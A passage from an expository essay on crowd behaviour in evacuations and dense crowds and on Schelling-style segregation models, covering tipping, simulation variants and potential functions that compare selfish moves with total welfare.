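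This problem disappears, however, if pushing speeds up the whole group, as Haghani, Sarvi and Shahhoseini (2019) found in *When 'push' does not come to 'shove'*. They asked 114 students to leave a basketball court at the University of Melbourne through doors between 60 and 120 cm wide, with three levels of rushing. At every width, the group got out fastest at the most competitive level, even with up to nine people per square metre behind the door.

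They suggested that their results might differ from Pamplona's because their students pushed but did not shove aggressively, or because of the number of people. Zuriguel (2020), one of the Pamplona researchers, partly agrees, writing that the flow seems to fall only when people push each other. Adrian, Seyfried and Sieben (2020), in *Crowds in front of bottlenecks at entrances*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that the effect occurs only when doors are narrower than 70 cm and people are very highly motivated. The first Pamplona door was slightly wider than that, so the limit can't be exact.

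The simulation also seems to have been too slow. In *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"*, Haghani and Ronchi (2023) report that it took at least about 120 seconds to empty the room of 200 people. At the Pamplona students' rate through a narrower door, 200 people would take 64 seconds without pushing and 76 seconds with it. Haghani and Ronchi add that there is no clear way to observe how fast somebody in a jam wants to move, so it's hard to say which part of the simulated curve applies to a real crowd.

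Overall, the experiments support "faster is slower" for narrow doors and people who shove hard, but not as a general rule that hurrying delays an evacuation. Safety advice often tells people not to rush, but following it at a wide exit could slow their escape.

Rushing can crowd people together as well as slow them down. Adrian and colleagues asked groups of students to walk through a gate 50 cm wide as though they were going to a concert. They first told each group that only people near the stage would see well, then that everyone would have a good view. In most groups, people packed more densely near the gate after the first instruction, by three or four people per square metre.

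Wider corridors leading to the gate made the crowd denser, because people formed a semicircle and converged from the sides. In the narrowest corridor, 1.2 metres wide, they stood two or three abreast, more like a queue. Participants rated this corridor fairer and more comfortable than the wider ones. They called pushing unfair, yet listed it as a way to get in faster.

### Do people in emergencies rush for the exit?

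Experiments in which researchers allow students to push are poor evidence of what people do in a fire. Helbing and colleagues described panicking people as pushing, losing coordination and copying each other, but disaster researchers have disputed that view of panic for decades.

Haghani and Ronchi checked the sources that Helbing and colleagues had cited. One was titled "The myth of panic". Another was Norris Johnson's study of the crush before a concert by The Who in Cincinnati in 1979, in which eleven people died. Helbing and colleagues cited it as evidence that a rush for seats can cause a stampede, but Johnson had found no sign of a stampede. Most of the competition he identified was between people trying to escape the crush.

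In interviews, survivors often describe people helping each other. Psychologists at the University of Sussex and elsewhere collected accounts from more than 90 survivors of the London bombings of July 2005. The University of Sussex reported that the psychologists found no mass panic and little selfishness, even though most survivors were among strangers and felt in danger of dying. People tied tourniquets and made bandages before the emergency services arrived.

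The same psychologists proposed that danger can turn strangers into a group. Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009), in *Everyone for themselves*, interviewed 21 survivors of various emergencies to test whether people who identified with the crowd supported each other more. They concluded that a crowd can help its members survive. In *Cooperation versus competition in a mass emergency evacuation*, a virtual-reality study with other colleagues, participants had to escape from a burning underground station, and the shared threat made them identify more strongly with the people around them.

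This evidence leaves out the people who died and the survivors who refused to be interviewed. *Emergencies inspire crowd cooperation, not panic* (BPS Research Digest, 2009) notes that those who refused might have told a different story, and that some of the events had happened more than 20 years earlier. The London bombings are also a weak test of whether people compete for exits, since survivors saw little hope of escape and had little to gain by pushing.

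*Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, a set of recommendations for emergency planners, states that panic is rare and mutual support is common, but that some people do overreact and not everyone helps. It adds that running away from danger is not necessarily panic.

So a planner shouldn't assume either that people in an emergency will trample each other or that kindness will keep the door clear. Frightened people who care about each other may still hurry, and someone who moves up quickly to make room for those behind presses on those in front. *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* (2013), a later review of these simulations, describes them as assuming that people in emergencies want to move faster and are more likely to copy each other, not that people behave asocially.

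Copying can cause trouble even when nobody pushes. In another of Helbing and colleagues' simulations, 90 people searched for two doors in a smoky room. If each searched alone, they found a door only by accident. If they all followed their neighbours, they tended to crowd at one door and leave the other almost unused. More people escaped when they combined the two approaches, because a few found the doors and others learned from them. Haghani and Ronchi say that real people imitate each other to some extent but also consider other things.

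### When the crowd moves its members

In a dense enough crowd, people can be carried along regardless of what they want. Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, measured this at the opening of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona, when more than 5,000 people pack into a square about 50 metres long and 20 wide. They filmed the crowd from the surrounding buildings in four years and tracked its movement.

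The crowd's density rose steadily in the last hour to about six people per square metre, and reached nine in places. At about four people per square metre, groups of hundreds abruptly began to move together in loops, each taking about 18 seconds. Nothing outside the crowd set this rhythm, and 18 seconds is much longer than any step or sway of a human body. Clockwise and anticlockwise loops were equally common. After the opening, when security staff split the crowd in two, each half moved in quicker loops, because the loops took less time in a smaller space.

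A group like this can weigh more than ten tons, so one person inside it can't stop it and has little control over their own movement.

Gu and colleagues built a mathematical model that reproduces the motion from the forces between the crowd, the ground and the walls, without assuming anything about how people behave. The people may still have had motives, but the model works without them. *When legs and bodies synchronize (2026)* offers a more detailed mechanism. In its simulations, people who keep losing and regaining their balance end up moving together in circles, each taking about 12 seconds.

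The researchers found the same looping motion in videos of the 2010 Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, Germany, shortly before a crush killed 21 people. That crowd had about eight people per square metre. But the motion doesn't always lead to deaths. According to Physics Today (2025), no one has reported a serious injury at the San Fermín opening in more than a century. Gu and Guiselin, in *The movements of a crowd are not chaotic but predictable*, suggest that this is because the opening lasts only an hour or two and people arrive with some knowledge of the risks.

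People's choices still make a crowd this dense. Each person who squeezes into the square gets a better place at the party and leaves slightly less room for everyone else, just as each car on Pigou's narrow road delays the others. Until the crowd starts to carry them, people can respond to a closed gate, a sign or a request to move back. After that, telling them to be calm or considerate won't help much, because they aren't choosing to press on anyone.

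The looping motion starts when people are moving less than the width of a body, so Gu and colleagues propose using security cameras to detect it in real time. In Pamplona it began about 30 minutes before the opening, while the crowd was still getting denser. An alarm at that point would give organisers time to close the entrances.

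## How can mild preferences produce separated neighbourhoods?

Schelling wanted to find out whether people with only mild preferences about their neighbours could end up living almost entirely among people like themselves. His 1971 paper models people along a line, people on a checkerboard, and people sharing one neighbourhood with a fixed boundary. These models gave Granovetter the idea of thresholds.

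Schelling was thinking of black and white Americans, but his models apply to any two groups that people can tell apart, such as officers and enlisted men. The models leave out organised discrimination and differences in income, which separate people by what they can afford. He said that both might matter more than individual choice on grounds of civil rights and fairness, but that with a subject this serious "even third place deserves attention".

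### Seventy people in a line

Schelling took 70 random digits and wrote a star or a zero for each, depending on whether it was odd or even. This gave him a line of 35 stars and 35 zeros. Each symbol stands for a person who looks at the four people on each side and wants at least four of those eight to be of their own kind. People near the ends have fewer neighbours and want half of them to be of their own kind.

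At the start, 12 stars and 14 zeros are discontent. They take turns from left to right, each moving to the nearest point where half their neighbours will be like them and squeezing in between two people. The star second from the left goes first. It passes six people and stops where two of the four people on its left and two of the four on its right are stars. Anyone who has become content by the time their turn comes stays where they are. Nobody tries to guess what the others will do.

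After this round, eight more people are discontent, because neighbours like them have left or unlike people have arrived. Once they have taken their turns, everyone is content. The line now has six solid blocks of 8, 15, 10, 15, 16 and 6 people, and 81.5% of all neighbours are alike, although nobody asked for more than half. Thirty of the 70 people have no unlike neighbours.

A much more mixed line would have satisfied everyone. If stars and zeros alternated, each person would have exactly four like neighbours out of eight. But people look for a place that is already good enough, and in a random line those are the places where several of their own kind happen to stand close together. Each person who joins makes the place more attractive to the next person of the same kind.

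Some of these people might prefer two or three unlike neighbours, as long as they aren't in the minority themselves. That doesn't break up the blocks, because they move towards the edge of their own block but never cross it.

Schelling then removed 17 of the zeros at random. All 18 remaining zeros were discontent, and after one round they formed a single block. When a group is small, there are few places where four of its members happen to be close together, so many people converge on each one. A limit on how far people can travel makes the blocks smaller, because fewer people can reach each place. Schelling let people who couldn't reach a satisfactory place settle for the nearest one with three like neighbours out of eight. Others then joined them, and everyone got the neighbourhood they wanted after a shorter trip.

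### The checkerboard

For his best-known model, Schelling drew a board of 13 rows and 16 columns and scattered 138 stars and zeros on it at random, leaving 70 squares empty. Each symbol represents a person, whose neighbours are whoever occupies the eight surrounding squares. Everyone wants at least half of their neighbours to be like them, and anyone who is discontent moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. Schelling did this by hand, and told readers they could repeat it in ten minutes with a roll of pennies and a roll of nickels.

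At the start, 53% of the zeros' neighbours were zeros, 46% of the stars' neighbours were stars, and 43 people were discontent. Schelling moved the discontent people in turn, working outwards from the centre, until nobody wanted to move. By then about five-sixths of the zeros' neighbours were zeros and four-fifths of the stars' neighbours were stars. The number of people with no neighbours of the other kind had risen from 13 to 54.

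He started again from the same layout, working from the top left corner. This time the sorting went further, and two-thirds of people had no unlike neighbours. The order of moves greatly affected who ended up where, but both boards were clearly segregated.

The degree of separation depends heavily on the share of like neighbours people demand. When both groups want about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, they end up with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one, and any pattern on the board is hard to see. When they want half, they end up with more than four like neighbours for every unlike one. A higher demand makes more people discontent at the start, sends each of them to a place with more of their own kind, and upsets more of the people who were content. Schelling found that these effects compound, so segregation rises steeply as the demand goes from about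 35% to 50%.

These figures are for groups of equal size. When one group is half as large as the other, a demand that about a third of neighbours be of one's own group is enough to change the smaller group's surroundings from one like neighbour for every two unlike ones to two like neighbours for every unlike one.

Schelling's extreme case is an area where everyone belongs to one group and newcomers from another arrive one at a time. The first newcomer has nobody from their own group to join. If later newcomers want any company from their group, the second settles next to the first, and so does the third. Even a mild preference therefore brings all the newcomers together. If they pack in closely enough, the original residents nearby start to leave.

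### How one move leads to another

Suppose everyone wants at least half their neighbours to be their own colour, and a blue resident has eight neighbours, four of them blue. If one of the blue neighbours moves away, the resident has three blue neighbours out of seven, which is too few. The person who left settles beside a red resident who had three red and three blue neighbours. That resident now has three red neighbours out of seven, which is also too few. One move has left two previously satisfied people dissatisfied, and when they leave they may have the same effect on others.

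The same move makes other people more content to stay where they are. The red neighbours the blue person left now have a larger share of red neighbours, and the blue neighbours the person joined have a larger share of blue ones, so both places become less mixed. The move's effect on these neighbours is an externality, like the delay each car on a busy road causes the others.

Rifaki (2026), in *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model*, calculated how far such chains spread on a board that is 90% full, where dissatisfied people move to a random empty square. When people want a quarter of their neighbours to be like them, each departure makes an average of 0.29 remaining neighbours dissatisfied. They may leave and upset others in turn, so one departure leads to about 1.4 in total, compared with about 1.6 when people want 30%. The number of people dissatisfied at the start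 differs more between the two cases. Taking both differences into account, Rifaki estimates that the chains displace about 9% of residents at a demand of 25% and about 28% at 30%.

Rifaki checked the calculation by moving one contented person at a time on boards that had settled. At demands of up to 32.5%, the average chain was within about 15% of the predicted length. Most of these moves upset nobody, but a few set off long chains.

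### People who want company and people who want mixing

Schelling also modelled people who don't mind living near the other group. Each wants three of the eight surrounding squares to hold people like them, and doesn't care whether the other five are empty or hold people from the other group. They end up about as segregated as people who insist on not being in the minority. Just over 75% of their neighbours are like them, and 38% have no neighbours from the other group. By gathering with their own group, they also move away from the other.

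Schelling then gave people an upper limit as well as a lower one. Someone with eight neighbours wants at least three but no more than six to be like them. People do mix under this rule, but it takes many more moves, and some may never find a suitable place. One group was about half the size of the other, so its members were scarce, and they ended up spread out in lines where more of the larger group could have them as neighbours. Some areas emptied in the middle, and nobody moved back in because they no longer wanted a square surrounded by their own kind. He remarked that these patterns were as striking as the segregated ones and looked just as far from random.

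### Sakoda's earlier checkerboard

According to Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, the psychologist James Sakoda put two groups on a checkerboard before Schelling did. Sakoda described his model in a five-page appendix to his doctoral dissertation, which he submitted to the University of California in 1949. The dissertation was about how people in the Minidoka camp behaved towards each other. During the Second World War, the American government had detained Sakoda, a US citizen of Japanese descent, and more than 100,000 other people of Japanese ancestry from the Pacific coast in camps. He published a developed version of the model in 1971 in the first issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology*, one issue before Schelling's paper.

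Sakoda's standard board has 64 squares and two groups of six. Each group has one attitude towards its own members and another towards the other group, usually +1, 0 or −1. For each square within reach, a person adds up their attitudes to everyone on the board, giving distant people less weight, and then moves to the square with the highest total. Sakoda found that groups that disliked each other formed about the same separate clusters whether they liked their own members or were neutral about them. So dislike alone can separate two groups, as the wish for company did in Schelling's experiment, and you can't tell from the final pattern which was the cause.

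Schelling's model is closely related to Sakoda's. If a person counts +1 for each like neighbour and −1 for each unlike one, and accepts any square with a total of at least 0, they are refusing to be in the minority, which is Schelling's usual rule. But to turn Sakoda's model into Schelling's, Hegselmann also had to make people count only the eight surrounding squares and accept any square that is good enough instead of looking for the best. He therefore calls Schelling's model an instance of Sakoda's only if these attitudes towards neighbours are treated as the core of Sakoda's model.

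Google Scholar lists two citations of Sakoda's paper from its first ten years. Sakoda died in 2005, the year Schelling won the Nobel prize. The only obituary Hegselmann could find was by a historian of origami, a field in which Sakoda was also an innovator.

### One neighbourhood with a boundary

On the line and the checkerboard, each person has a slightly different neighbourhood. Schelling also modelled a single area with a fixed boundary, where people care about the overall ratio of the two groups but not about who lives next door. The area could also represent a club, a workplace or a church. Everyone prefers this area to the alternatives, as long as the ratio suits them.

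A person's tolerance is the highest ratio of the other group to their own at which they will stay. A tolerance schedule shows how many people in a group would accept each ratio. In Schelling's first example, 100 white people and 50 black people might live in the area. The most tolerant white person accepts up to two black residents for every white one, the median accepts one, and the least tolerant accepts none, with the others spread evenly in between. Black people's tolerance of white residents is spread in the same way.

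The least tolerant people leave first and come back last, so the residents are always the most tolerant members of their group. If the least tolerant resident in a group is content, so are the others in that group. When 75 white people live there, the least tolerant of them accepts at most one black resident for every two white residents, so all 75 are content with up to 37 black residents. In general, W white residents all accept up to W(100 − W)/50 black residents, and B black residents all accept up to B(50 − B)/25 white residents.

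| Residents from one group | If they are white, black residents they all accept | If they are black, white residents they all accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 16 |
| 25 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 40 | 48 | 16 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 75 | 37.5 | – |
| 100 | 0 | – |

Suppose 25 white and 25 black people live in the area, all of them content. But 50 white people accept a ratio of one to one, so another 25 would like to move in. The first to do so brings the number of white residents to 26. The table's last column never goes above 25, so no group of black residents, of any size, would all accept 26 white neighbours. The least tolerant black resident leaves, which makes the ratio worse for the next one, who leaves too. This continues until no black residents remain, and white people keep arriving until all 100 live there.

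An area that starts with more black residents can instead become all black. *Residential Segregation* (2009), a set of lecture notes, gives examples of both outcomes. An area that starts with five white and eight black residents ends up all black, but with five white and seven black residents it ends up all white. With about 22 white and 34 black residents, nobody would want to move in or out, but the smallest disturbance would lead to the area becoming all white or all black.

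### When a mixture lasts

Now suppose each group has 100 people, the most tolerant accept a ratio of five to one, and the median accepts 2.5 to one. If 80 of each live in the area, they are all content. The 20 from each group who live elsewhere are the least tolerant, and none of them would accept even a one-to-one ratio, so nobody moves in. If an 81st white person came anyway, the white residents would all be content only with 76 or fewer black residents, so one of them would leave. The mixture therefore returns to 80–80. The 25–25 mixture could not recover this way, because 25 people outside were waiting to come in.

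Haw and Hogan (2017), in *A dynamical systems model of unorganized segregation*, turned Schelling's diagrams into equations and solved them. When tolerance is evenly spread and the groups are the same size, a lasting mixture is possible only if some members of each group accept being outnumbered three to one. Schelling had reached the same figure from his diagrams.

People may not reach an 80–80 mixture even when one is available. If the area starts out all white, more than 25 black people would have to move in together. None of them would move in alone, because the first would have 100 white neighbours.

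Haw and Hogan also corrected Schelling's assumption that tipping begins when the area reaches a ratio that some residents won't accept. If 85 white and 70 black people live in the area where 80–80 is stable, some white residents leave while black people keep moving in, and the area settles at 80–80. It tips only if a disturbance pushes it outside the range of mixtures from which it returns to 80–80. Schelling did point out that even if most people can tolerate the same share of the other group, the area will usually tip at a different share.

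Nobody in this model has to dislike the other group. Schelling noticed that the same schedules could describe people who like mixed neighbourhoods, but not enough to live in one as a small minority. The model gives the same results for them because their limits are the same.

### Why less tolerance can help

Too many tolerant people can destroy a mixture. Suppose again that the most tolerant people accept a ratio of five to one, but there are 100 white people and only 50 black people. However many black residents there are, they would all accept at most 62 white residents. Many more white people than that are willing to come, and they keep moving in until all the black residents have left.

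A limit of 40 white residents keeps the area mixed, with 40 residents of each group. Of the 50 black people, 40 accept 40 white neighbours, and the other ten stay away because they are less tolerant. The 40 most tolerant white people would accept far more than 40 black neighbours, so they stay.

The limit isn't necessary if the 60 least tolerant white people become unwilling to live with any black people. They then stay away, and the area again settles at 40–40. As Schelling put it, their absence protects the mixture, whether others exclude them or they "merely exclude themselves". Making all white people somewhat less tolerant would not work, because the 40 who live in the area must remain tolerant enough to stay.

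Limits don't always work this easily. In the example with 100 white and 50 black people, where even the most tolerant accept at most two neighbours of the other colour for each of their own, Schelling limited both groups. With 20 of each, for instance, all the residents would be content. By his formulas, limiting only the white residents would also work, but only if the limit were between 22 and 24. With a higher limit the black residents would leave, and with a lower one so many black people would move in that the white residents would leave.

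It also matters where people go when they leave. Haw and Hogan (2019), in *A dynamical systems model of unorganised segregation in two neighbourhoods*, modelled two neighbourhoods in which anyone who leaves one must move to the other. An even split of both groups between the two is always an equilibrium, but it isn't stable. If the groups are the same size and people judge both places by the same standards, a mixture can last only if the most tolerant people accept being outnumbered by more than six to one, twice the figure for a single neighbourhood. The people in the 80–80 example accept five to one at most, so a mixture of them wouldn't last.

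Schelling had found the same when he gave those people only one alternative place to live. But the restriction helped when there were 100 white and 50 black people with the same tolerance, because all the black people and some of the white people could then live together in the preferred area. Haw and Hogan found that, with two neighbourhoods, limiting one group's numbers can destroy a lasting mixture and may not produce one.

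### How long do the blocks get?

Schelling tried a few dozen layouts by hand and could not rule out that the result depended on luck or on the size of his board. In *The Math of Segregation*, Hayes (2013) explains how computer scientists later proved some results about the version of Schelling's model set on a line.

Christina Brandt and three colleagues joined the ends of the line to make a ring. People count themselves and a fixed number of neighbours on each side, and want at least half of that total to be like them. Pairs of discontent people of opposite kinds, chosen at random, swap places. Brandt and colleagues proved that the ring settles into blocks whose typical length depends on how many neighbours people count, not on how many people there are.

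The blocks stop growing because of what Brandt and colleagues called firewalls. If people count four neighbours on each side, five people of the same kind in a row will never move. Each counts the other four, so at least five of the nine people they count, including themselves, are of their own kind. No one of the other kind can settle among them. Firewalls of both kinds form all along the ring, and the blocks that grow from them soon run into each other. In an example with 120 people, 60 short runs became eight blocks.

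George Barmpalias, Richard Elwes and Andy Lewis-Pye worked out what happens at other levels of demand. Below about 35%, the ring changes little. Between 35% and 50% it separates into longer blocks than at 50%, so more tolerant people end up more segregated. This happens because fewer firewalls form, and each block has more room to grow before it meets another. Schelling's shrinking minority gathered in larger blocks for a similar reason. Above 50%, the ring splits into two halves.

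These proofs don't extend to the checkerboard, where the border between two groups can be any shape.

### Does the result survive different rules?

Researchers often change the rules of Schelling's checkerboard, sometimes without saying much about it. In *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2026) compared 54 versions. They varied how people search for a new home (nearby, at random or in between), when they take it (always, only if it is better, or only if it is good enough), how many places they look at before giving up, and whether several people can share a square.

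In 14 versions, the groups stay mixed when people demand few neighbours like themselves, and separate once the demand passes a threshold, usually between 35% and 50%. In 20 others, they also separate past that threshold, but stay mixed if the demand exceeds a second one, typically between 50% and 80%. In ten versions they never clearly separate, and in the last ten the outcome depends on how far people search.

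When people demand very many like neighbours, neighbourhoods can stay mixed even though the residents dislike it. If people insist on, say, 80% like neighbours and move only to places that offer it, they stay where they are and remain unhappy, because a random board has almost no such places. If they move to any empty square, they keep moving without ever sorting themselves out. Hayes saw this when he ran a popular version of the model in which people move to a random empty square. Once they demanded more than 75% like neighbours, they never settled, and he called the result "integration that everyone hates".

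Boke and colleagues found that both problems go away if people will move to a better place even when it still isn't good enough. The groups then separate at high demands too. This rule is also closer to how people look for a home. In most of the ten versions that never clearly separate, people search only nearby squares and either take whatever is empty or soon stop looking. So Schelling's result depends on the rules, but the exceptions are largely versions in which people search badly.

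The threshold depends on how many neighbours people count. In most of these simulations, people consider everyone within ten squares, about 300 squares in all. With Schelling's eight squares and his rule of moving to the nearest good place, the threshold is about 30%. Rifaki also found that the threshold rises with neighbourhood size, from about 25% with eight neighbours to 40% with 168. In a random mixture, close to half of a person's 168 neighbours will nearly always be like them, while someone with eight neighbours will often have only two or three like them, so fewer people are discontent at the start when neighbourhoods are large. Schelling had noticed that larger neighbourhoods weakened the sorting, at least when demands were moderate.

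Because neighbourhoods are small, some changes in preferences also make no difference. Someone with eight neighbours who wants at least 26% of them to be like them needs three similar neighbours, and so does someone who wants 28%. Rifaki proved that if two boards start out the same and have the same random draws, they will develop identically even if people demand 26% on one and 28% on the other.

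### A sharp change, but what kind?

Physicists have compared the switch from mixed to segregated neighbourhoods with the way iron becomes magnetic as it cools. At the critical temperature, each atom influences the whole piece of metal, however large. In 2009, Laetitia Gauvin and colleagues reported similar behaviour in Schelling's model, using boards of up to 60 squares a side.

Rifaki ran more than 12,500 simulations on boards of up to 320 squares a side and found no sign of it. The change is abrupt, but it happens at about the same demand on boards of every size, and the influence of one place on another fades within three to six squares. Rifaki also repeated the 2009 simulations on boards of the same sizes and did not get the earlier result. If this is right, the separated areas come from many small, local chains of moves, not from anything that spans the whole city.

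Rifaki also let demands vary from person to person. The most intolerant people then set off the sorting, even when the average person was fairly tolerant. They moved first, and their moves led others to leave who would otherwise have stayed.

In all these simulations, the number of people in each group stays the same. *Symmetric preferences, asymmetric outcomes* (van Dissel, Pham and Merbis, 2026) lets people enter and leave the city. Residents in its model affect the chance that an empty home nearby will fill with someone of their own group, and the chance that a neighbour will leave, but they have no threshold and don't try to be satisfied. The rules are the same for both groups.

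If people attract the other kind more than their own, the city is more mixed than it would be by chance. If they attract their own kind more, patches form, but the two groups remain about equal in number. Once that attraction passes a critical strength, one group takes over most of the city. The rules don't favour either group, so which one takes over is random.

Unlike Rifaki, van Dissel and colleagues do find a change much like the one in a magnet. The two results are compatible because the change in the open city is in how many people of each group live there, and those numbers are fixed in a closed city. In Schelling's line, the 35 stars and 35 zeros could only change places. If people can leave, a group with the same preferences as the other group can almost disappear.

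## What do self-interested moves maximise, if not everyone's welfare?

When the stars and zeros on Schelling's checkerboard stopped moving, the residents they represented all had the share of like neighbours they wanted. An outsider may regret the separation, but the residents had lost nothing by their own standards.

Pancs and Vriend (2003), in *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited*, trace this to the preferences Schelling chose. People in his model are as happy when all their neighbours are like them as when half are, so a completely separated city can be just as good for them as an evenly mixed one.

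Moves can still hurt other residents along the way. *Dynamic models of residential segregation* (Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen, 2012) compares cities that differ by one swap. Suppose two blocks each have ten red and ten green residents, all satisfied with an even split. If a red resident of the first block swaps with a green resident of the second, both movers remain satisfied because each is in a majority of 11 to 9. But the nine reds left in the first block and the nine greens left in the second are in the minority, so 18 people are worse off. If the sorting continues until each block has only one colour, everyone is satisfied again.

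### When everyone prefers a mixture

Pancs and Vriend changed people's preferences to see whether separation could leave them worse off at the end. They put ten people of each kind on a board of 25 squares and let them move, one at a time, to the empty square they liked best. Everyone liked an even mixture best. They liked a neighbourhood less the more their own kind outnumbered the other, and liked being in the minority least.

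The two kinds ended up completely separated in 98% of 1,000 runs, compared with 91% under Schelling's preferences. On average, 73% of people's neighbours were like them, though everyone wanted 50%.

Pancs and Vriend then made people dislike being surrounded by their own kind exactly as much as by the other kind. On the board, most of the separation disappeared, and with 8,000 people the result looked much like a random arrangement. So on a board, people separate because they would rather be in a large majority than a small minority.

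On a ring, where newcomers move in between two people, even these balanced preferences led to complete separation. An evenly mixed spot is always available, but whoever takes it leaves someone else without one.

These results suggest that teaching people to value mixed neighbourhoods could backfire. The city might separate anyway, and people who used to be content there would now be unhappy.

Zhang (2004), in *Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world*, explained why a city can become segregated even when everyone prefers a mixture. His model city is a board of 10,000 homes, all occupied, and black and white residents move by swapping homes. Each resident has eight neighbours and gets the highest payoff, 1, when four are of their own colour. The payoff is 0 when none are and 0.6 when all eight are. Two people will probably swap if one gains more than the other loses, because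 the winner can pay the loser. Occasionally, people also swap for reasons unrelated to colour.

Zhang started with a perfect checkerboard, in which everyone gets a payoff of 1. After a long time the colours had separated almost completely, so most people were getting 0.6.

Suppose a white resident has two white neighbours and six black ones, and a black resident elsewhere has two black neighbours and six white ones. Each gets 0.5. If they swap homes, each has six neighbours of their own colour and gets 0.8. But the swap makes the mostly black area blacker and the mostly white area whiter, which the neighbours in both places dislike.

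A swap in the other direction rarely happens. A white resident with seven white neighbours gets 0.7, and would get 0.9 with five. But a black resident with three black neighbours would have to accept a home with only one, and drop from 0.75 to 0.25. The white resident's gain of 0.2 can't make up for the black resident's loss of 0.5.

The outcome depends on people preferring eight neighbours of their own colour to none, however strongly they prefer the even mixture. If eight and none were both worth 0, the first swap would gain the two movers nothing, since six like neighbours would be worth the same 0.5 as two.

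### Potential functions

Zhang used a potential function to prove that his city separates. This is a single quantity that rises whenever someone makes a move that benefits them. In Zhang's city, it is minus the number of neighbouring pairs of different colours. In the first swap above, the two movers go from 12 neighbours of the other colour between them to four. In the second, they would have gone from six to ten. Any swap that benefits the two movers together reduces the number of mixed pairs, so the city tends towards the pattern with the fewest, although no resident wants that.

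The American economist Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that a potential function exists whenever people choose among things like roads and the payoff from using each one depends only on how many others use it. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the general definition in 1996. An exact potential changes by the same amount as the mover's own payoff, while a looser form only has to change in the same direction.

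When no single move can raise the potential, nobody can gain by moving alone, so the pattern is an equilibrium. Each move that benefits the mover raises the potential, and there are only so many patterns, so these moves must eventually stop. There may still be several equilibria, some with higher potential than others. If people occasionally make moves that don't benefit them, they can leave an equilibrium with low potential, such as Zhang's checkerboard, and in the long run they spend nearly all their time in the one with the highest potential.

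Pigou's two roads show how the potential differs from everyone's welfare. Let x be the share of drivers on the narrow road, which takes 60x minutes, while the wide road always takes 60. The average trip takes

x × 60x + (1 − x) × 60 = 60x² + 60 − 60x minutes,

which is lowest when x is one half.

To find what selfish drivers minimise, we add them to the roads one at a time and write down how long the trip takes each of them when they join. The first on the narrow road needs almost no time and the last needs 60x minutes, so the average is 30x. Everyone on the wide road needs 60. The average over all drivers is

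x × 30x + (1 − x) × 60 = 30x² + 60 − 60x,

which is lowest when x is 1, with everybody on the narrow road. (Drivers want less time, not more, so the potential function is minus this quantity.)

| Share on the narrow road | What selfish drivers minimise | Average minutes per trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| 1/4 | 46.9 | 48.75 |
| 1/2 | 37.5 | 45 |
| 3/4 | 31.9 | 48.75 |
| All | 30 | 60 |

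A driver who switches to the narrow road when half the others are on it saves 30 minutes, and the total used to calculate the middle column falls by the same amount. That total leaves out the delay the switch causes other drivers, because it includes each trip at the length it had when its driver joined the road.

### When the potential and the welfare agree

Selfish moves sometimes maximise total welfare. Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen proved that in a city of equally good blocks this happens when each extra neighbour of a given kind always adds or subtracts the same amount of satisfaction. The potential is then half the total satisfaction. For example, if every red resident values each red neighbour at 1, a red resident with no red neighbours who moves next to three gains 3, and the three gain 1 each. The total rises by 6, which is twice the mover's gain, and the same ratio holds for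 every move.

Pigou's narrow road also slows by the same amount with each extra car, but it takes no time when empty, while the other road takes an hour. If the two roads were identical, selfish drivers would split evenly, which would also be best for the group.

Segregation can even maximise residents' total welfare, as it does in another paper by Zhang (2004), *A Dynamic Model of Residential Segregation*. In its model, white residents slightly prefer white neighbours, black residents don't mind, and homes cost more in crowded areas. White residents pay extra to live together and black residents choose the cheaper areas, so the two groups separate. The total excludes whoever receives the rent. The segregated city in Zhang's other model looks the same on a map, but its residents' total welfare is far below the maximum.

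### A city with an exact solution

*Competition between collective and individual dynamics* (Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues, 2009) models a city simple enough to calculate where selfish moves lead and how far the result falls short of the best possible one. The city has many blocks, each with the same number of flats, and people care only about how full their own block is. Their satisfaction rises in a straight line from almost 0 in an almost empty block to 1 in a half-full one, then falls in a straight line to m, a number between 0 and 1, in a full one. Half the city's flats are occupied, so everyone would get 1 if people spread evenly across the blocks.

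The researchers also modelled people of two colours who cared only about how many neighbours of their own colour they had. Selfish moves then led to single-colour blocks.

They called their potential function the "link" because it connects what individuals gain to the state of the whole city. The link is the sum, over all blocks, of the satisfaction each resident would get on arrival if people entered the empty block one at a time. In a block with 100 flats and m = 0.5, the first person gets 0.02, the 50th gets 1 and the 87th gets 0.63. The block's sum is about 25 when it is half full and about 55 when it has 87 residents.

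When someone moves, their old block's sum loses its last entry and their new block's sum gains one. The new entry minus the old one is exactly what the mover gains, so every selfish move raises the link, which is the total of all the blocks' sums. The city settles where the link is highest.

Suppose the city has 36 blocks of 100 flats and 1,800 people:

| | Every block half full | About 21 blocks 87% full, the rest empty |
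|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction of each resident | 1 | 0.63 |
| Total satisfaction | 1,800 | about 1,140 |
| Link | about 900 | about 1,140 |

Moving from the first pattern to the second lowers the residents' satisfaction by over a third but raises the link. The link's running sum is 0.5 per resident in a half-full block, because the early arrivals found the block nearly empty. With 87 residents, it reaches its maximum of 0.63 per resident. A simulation of this city with a little randomness ended with 20 blocks about 90% full and 16 empty.

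### Why the ideal city falls apart

When every block is half full, nobody can gain by moving, because anyone who joins another block becomes its 51st resident and gets 0.99 instead of 1. But suppose two people leave the same block anyway, perhaps to be near friends. The 48 who remain get 0.96 each, and any of them can now get 0.99 by moving to another half-full block. Nobody wants to replace them, since a newcomer would get only 0.98. So a third person leaves, which gives the rest an even better reason to go, and people keep leaving until the block is empty. Grauwin and colleagues call this an avalanche.

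The crowded city is much harder to escape. A person who moves from an 87% full block into an empty one drops from 0.63 to 0.02. At least 32 people must move together for each of them to be better off, and 50 moving together could get 1 each.

Externalities drive the avalanche, because people who move ignore how they affect both the block they leave and the block they join.

### How much people have to care

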